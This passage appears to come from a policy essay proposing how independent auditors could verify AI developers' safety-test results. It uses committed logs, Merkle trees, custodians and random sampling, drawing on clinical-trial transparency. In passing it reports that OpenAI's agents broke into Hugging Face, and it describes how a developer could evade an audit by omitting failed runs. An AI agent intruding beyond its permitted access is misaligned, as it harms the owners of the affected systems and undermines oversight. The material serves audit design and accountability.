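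| Twitter's archive | Twitter | Twitter, for the full files; the rest are public | Researchers' own computers | Nobody | Not for missing operations | Twitter, but public copies remain |
| Meta Content Library | Meta | Meta, after a check by CASD | Clean room at Meta or Michigan | Meta's software or ICPSR staff | Partly, against users' feeds | Meta |
| Myanmar records given to the UN | Facebook, partly at investigators' request | Facebook, within US law | On copies the investigators hold | The investigators | No | Facebook, for further records |
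| Mnemonic | Archivists and local groups | Mnemonic | Depends on the request | Depends on the request | Not for a whole war | Mnemonic |
| EU vetted access | Researchers propose, a regulator approves | The regulator | The regulator decides | Depends on where the data is | Hardly, without a full inventory | The regulator sets an end date |
| Invited AI evaluators | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer's interface | The developer often has influence | No | The developer |
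| EleutherAI's trial | The data's owner | The owner | The owner's computers | The owner | No | The owner |
| Gemini trial | The evaluators, who bring questions | Google | An enclave in Google's cloud | Both sides agree beforehand | Does not arise | Whoever started the enclave |

Strict control of researchers did not make the data more complete. Outsiders found gaps only when they had a second source to compare it with, such as another Facebook report or an ordinary user's feed. EU law lets a regulator admit researchers and decide when their access ends, but only the platform has a full list of the data it holds.

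AI developers keep similar control even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

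### What clinical trials can teach

Drug companies once had as much control over their trial data as AI developers have over their tests. *Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen, 2024) draws on how this changed to argue for better access to platform data. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of data differ. Clinical datasets are smaller and more standardised, patients give informed consent, and a social media account may reveal political activity that no medical file contains. The paper examines which rules and institutions made access to trial data work, and whether they would also work for platforms.

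Until the 2000s, drug companies could publish their favourable trials and keep the others secret. After Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, researchers found that data held by the company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had shown warning signs nearly three and a half years earlier. Morten and colleagues argue that independent access to such data could have averted at least 39,000 deaths.

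In 2007 Congress required the FDA to publish a summary of the evidence within 30 days of approving a new drug. Companies also had to submit results from all but the earliest trials to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. They later had to add each trial's protocol and statistical plan, which let outsiders compare what a company had planned to measure with what it reported. In 2014 researchers used an FDA package to find errors in Roche's reporting on its flu drug Tamiflu.

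Industry groups had warned that disclosure would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation, and one threatened to sue. Morten and colleagues say no real harm to privacy or innovation has followed. They favour wider access, and some harms might never become public, but the record since 2007 is still better evidence than the industry groups' warnings.

They draw three lessons. First, the benefits of research on secret data are hard to predict, so a custodian should not demand proof of them in advance. Second, a law needs an institution that can collect the data and expose companies that withhold it. Companies should not decide who gets access or which results appear. Third, access should depend on the type of data. Summary results can be public, while individual patients' records go only to vetted researchers. Health Canada also shows trade secrets to approved researchers who agree to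 keep them confidential.

All three lessons apply to AI. A developer could publish its test plan and total number of runs, and let only vetted auditors read the transcripts. But drug companies hand over their data because they cannot sell a drug without approval, whereas AI developers can usually release a model without anyone's permission. A law or a large customer would have to pressure them to share their data.

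### Where safety data differs

Unlike a post about a massacre, which stays just as useful however many historians read it, a test question can lose its value if it leaks. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that contamination raises scores more in larger models. An audit therefore uses up part of the dataset, so auditors have a good reason to read only a sample.

Some test items are also dangerous in themselves. Removing a refugee's name from survey answers protects the refugee and leaves most of the information. But if someone removes the dangerous steps from a model's answer about a pathogen, an auditor can no longer tell whether the answer would have worked.

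A safety dataset is easier to audit than platform data in one respect, because most test transcripts describe no real person. Only the user incident records need the same kind of privacy protection as platform data, such as noise added to published counts.

Most importantly, an AI developer writes its own test. Facebook could leave out posts, but it had not written them to measure its own conduct. An AI developer can choose easy questions, set a generous pass mark and score every answer correctly by that standard. The clinical precedent is especially useful because drug companies also design their own trials. Auditors need the test plan and scoring rules as well as the scores, and subject experts have to judge whether the questions are hard enough.

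### Logging every run

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 200 of 20,000 test items, or 1 per cent. The developer has a transcript and a score for each item, and 500 incident records from users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what developers have implemented. The design below combines existing methods, though nobody seems to have used them together on a dataset like this.

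The developer starts by logging records as they are created. When a test run begins, before anyone knows the result, its software gives the run a number and records the time, item and model version. It adds the transcript and score when the run ends. Runs that crash or that staff abandon keep their numbers. If the log contains 21,400 runs and the final file contains 20,000, the developer has to explain the other 1,400.

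The model version matters because a developer may be tempted to test one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so auditors can tell whether two versions are the same without learning how either works. Each incident record also gets a number as soon as a user's report arrives or a filter flags a conversation. The software replaces names and account details with codes before the record enters the log, so auditors will later see the version that was logged.

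### Committing to the records

Next, the developer publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes the contents of the log without revealing them. This is like giving someone a letter in a locked box and keeping the key. The developer can reveal the log later but can't replace it.

Commitments rely on a hash function, which archives also use to detect tampering. A hash is short, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. For a record x, the developer computes

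L = h(r ‖ x)

where h is the hash function, r is a secret random string and ‖ means joining the two together. Without r, an outsider could work out a score of 0 or 1 by hashing both and seeing which one matched.

Publishing 20,000 separate hashes would be clumsy. A *Merkle tree* combines them into one, called the root, by hashing them in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, and so on. With four records the calculation is

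A = h(L₁ ‖ L₂)

B = h(L₃ ‖ L₄)

root = h(A ‖ B)

Suppose an auditor wants to check that record 3 was in the dataset when the developer published the root. The developer supplies the record, its random string, and the hashes L₄ and A. The auditor computes L₃, then B, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. If even a comma in record 3 has changed since then, the roots will not match. The auditor learns nothing about the other three records.

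Proofs stay short as the dataset grows, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold. The log of 21,400 runs and 500 incidents needs 15 levels, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. A proof for one record takes at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes the same type of tree for committing to an AI training dataset.

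The developer should publish a new root every day while testing continues. It can then prove that each day's log contains the previous day's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains this method for public logs of website certificates, the files that browsers use to check a site's identity. In its example, three hashes are enough to prove that a log of seven entries contains an earlier log of six.

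They also warn that a dishonest operator could show different people different versions of a log. The developer should therefore publish each root and also send it to a regulator and the custodian, so that anyone can compare the copies.

### What a commitment leaves out

A root covers only the records that someone put into the tree. Suppose the developer first runs the test on a computer that isn't connected to the log, finds 300 embarrassing failures, drops those questions and then runs the rest officially. The root will be valid and every later proof will succeed, because the missing runs were never in the tree.

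The designers of website certificate logs want browsers to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, so leaving out a certificate would make it useless. Safety tests create the opposite incentive, because a developer that leaves out a failed run loses nothing and gets a better score.

To find such omissions, auditors need records that the developer did not write or cannot easily change:

- **Computing records.** If each run takes three minutes on one chip, 21,400 runs take 1,070 hours. A cloud provider's bill for 1,400 hours would leave 330 hours unexplained, enough for 6,600 more runs.
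- **Graders' invoices.** An outside firm that charged for grading 24,000 transcripts could show that some are missing from a file of 20,000.
- **Question writers' own copies.** Outside experts who wrote 800 biology questions could check whether all 800 are in the tree.
- **Receipts for incident reports.** Users, hospitals or companies that report harm could get a numbered receipt and later ask whether their report is in the log.

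*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a check of this type, in which a funding agency compares the hash of each application that an AI system scored with the hash of the original in the agency's files. The original comes from the applicant, so the agency has a record that the AI system did not produce.

Independent records won't reveal everything. Extra computing hours could come from crashed jobs or unrelated work, and a developer that runs its tests in its own data centre controls those records too. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and concludes that the top two are not yet feasible. The highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Detecting omissions is therefore likely to remain the weakest part of any audit for some time.

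### Placing a copy and choosing auditors

Once testing ends, the developer sends an encrypted copy of the dataset to a custodian, such as a university with a secure data centre. The custodian recomputes the root to confirm that the copy matches the commitment. If each of the 20,000 transcripts has 20,000 tokens of about four characters, the dataset takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, so storage costs little.

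The incident records already contain codes in place of names and account details, so a court that subpoenaed the custodian would not get those details from it. The developer may withhold, say, 400 test items too dangerous for a university to hold, and send the custodian only their hashes, which are enough to recompute the root. Auditors who draw one of these items read it in a supervised government office. A random sample of 299 items would include about six of the withheld items.

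An outside body then checks the auditors' expertise, security and financial ties, and assigns a team to the developer. The developer can object if an auditor works for a competitor, but the outside body decides. This follows Morten and colleagues' advice to take control over access away from companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation scheme, standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

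The developer pays a fixed fee to the outside body before the audit starts, because paying the auditor directly would give the auditor a reason to please the developer.

### Drawing the sample

The auditors must sample transcripts after the developer has committed to them, because otherwise the developer could find out which ones the auditors would read and correct only those. Neither side should control the selection, so the custodian could seed a random number generator with the published root combined with the numbers from a later public lottery draw. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the selection was fair.

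The number of items depends on how small an error rate the auditors want to detect. If a share p of the items have the wrong score, the chance that n random items include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.01, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

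| Share of scores that are wrong | Wrong scores among 20,000 | Random items to read |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a very large dataset, so it slightly overstates the sample needed. With 20,000 items, a sample of about 2,800 would be enough for the last row. Financial auditors use nearly the same figures. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces numbers from an accountants' guide, gives an upper limit on the error rate of 1.0 per cent when a sample of 300 contains no errors. The limit rises to 1.6 per cent with one error and 2.1 per cent with two. Two errors in 300 could mean as many as about 420 wrong scores among the 20,000 items.

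Even if auditors find no errors in a sample of 299, the true failure rate could be 2 per cent, twice the developer's reported rate, should all the undetected errors be harmful answers marked as safe. Auditors should state this limit alongside their result.

An auditor also learns little about small topics from a single random sample. Suppose 600 of the 20,000 items concern biological weapons. Only about nine of them would appear in a sample of 299, and if 5 per cent of the 600 were scored wrongly, those nine would have a 37 per cent chance of including an error. A separate sample of 59 items from the 600 would have a 95 per cent chance. PCAOB's *Audit Sampling*, a standard from the body that oversees US company auditors, notes that careful design can achieve the same objective with a smaller sample.

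The auditors would then read 358 test items (less than 2 per cent of the dataset), or fewer if the two samples overlap. They could begin with 59 of the 500 incident records and read more if they found an error. They would have to read 225 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error if five records, or 1 per cent, were wrong.

### Reading the sample and publishing the results

The auditors work in a clean room run by the custodian, who logs their activity but doesn't share the log with the developer. For each item, they check the proof against the published root and read the question, the scoring rule and the answer. They grade the answer before they see the developer's score, so that it can't influence them.

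The calculation above assumes that auditors recognise every error they read. If they notice only four in five, they need 373 items, not 299, to detect a 1 per cent error rate. An auditor who wrongly disputes 2 per cent of correct scores would report about six errors in a sample of 299 that contains none. Two people should therefore grade each item independently, with a third deciding when they disagree.

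Auditors can't always tell from reading a transcript whether the model gave that answer to that question. Goyal and colleagues studied a related problem by training 1,500 small models, then training a detector to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response or its response to a different input. Access to the models' internal calculations mattered most, and extra data or computing power could not fully replace it. The models were far simpler than a chatbot, but the result suggests that auditors should not rely on transcripts alone. They could ask the model some of the sampled questions again and check whether it fails about as often as before. If the original test ran in a hardware enclave, an attestation could link each answer to the model and question.

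Before any results leave the clean room, the custodian checks them for test questions, dangerous details and information about users. The developer can flag a passage it considers dangerous, but the outside body decides whether to remove it. If OpenAI's investigators had worked under this rule, the company could not have deleted a finding just because it was non-public.

Finally, the outside body publishes the report on a date set before the audit began. The developer gets ten working days to correct factual errors, and its response appears with the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends letting companies correct mistakes without influencing the conclusions. It also suggests giving the company's board, and in some cases regulators, the full report when the public version has to omit sensitive details. The audit report identifies the model version and expires when the developer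 makes a major change to the model.

### Developers' objections

**Leaks.** A stolen transcript could help someone make a weapon, and the instructions in it can't be changed like a leaked password. A custodian that served several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves. These are good reasons to keep the most dangerous items out of the shared copy.

For the rest, the added risk seems modest. The developer's own staff and contractors already handle these files, and the auditors would read only a small sample. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access. Two of them, theft of the model and tampering with it, hardly arise here because the auditors never get the model's weights. Accidental exposure, stolen login details and accounts that stay open too long remain dangers, but the custodian can reduce them with supervised rooms and automatic expiry dates.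 If the sampled questions leaked, the developer could replace them and keep more than 98 per cent of its test.

**Cost.** Reading is the easiest cost to estimate. If two people each spend 20 minutes on each of the 358 items, the reading takes about 240 hours and costs about $36,000 at $150 an hour. Six people could finish in a week. The logging system, secure rooms and lawyers would cost more, and a small developer might struggle to pay.

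Most of those costs fall in the first year, because the same software and contracts would work for later models. Lawmakers could also limit the requirement to developers of the most advanced models. If a developer finds one form of access too expensive or sensitive, it may be able to offer another. Goyal and colleagues found that for some tasks, such as measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, more data or computing power could make up for less access to the model. Their tests on manipulation show that this doesn't always work.

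**Liability.** A published list of errors could become evidence in a lawsuit, which might discourage a developer from keeping careful records. A developer that lost sales, or a customer who relied on a favourable report, could also sue the auditor.

A law could protect auditors who follow accepted procedures, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, without excusing developers for harm their models cause. It could also prevent courts from treating an error that the developer promptly corrected as proof of negligence. A developer that refused an audit could still be held liable, because a court could demand the original records. Legally requiring developers to keep those records would prevent careful ones from being worse off than those that delete everything.

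**Auditors' competence.** Developers know their tests better than anyone, and they employ many of the people best able to judge those tests. An outsider might mistake an unusual but correct score for an error and damage a company's reputation. The risk is serious in a small field, and accreditation alone won't remove it.

The outside body could measure the auditors' accuracy by mixing 50 transcripts with agreed scores into the sample, without saying which they are, and publishing how many the auditors got right. For biology questions, it should appoint biologists, even if they know little about AI. The developer can explain its scoring rules in writing before the reading starts, which gives the auditors its expertise without giving it a say in the scores. If qualified experts still disagree about one answer in ten, the scoring rule is probably too vague to support a claim that the model fails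 only 1 per cent of the time.
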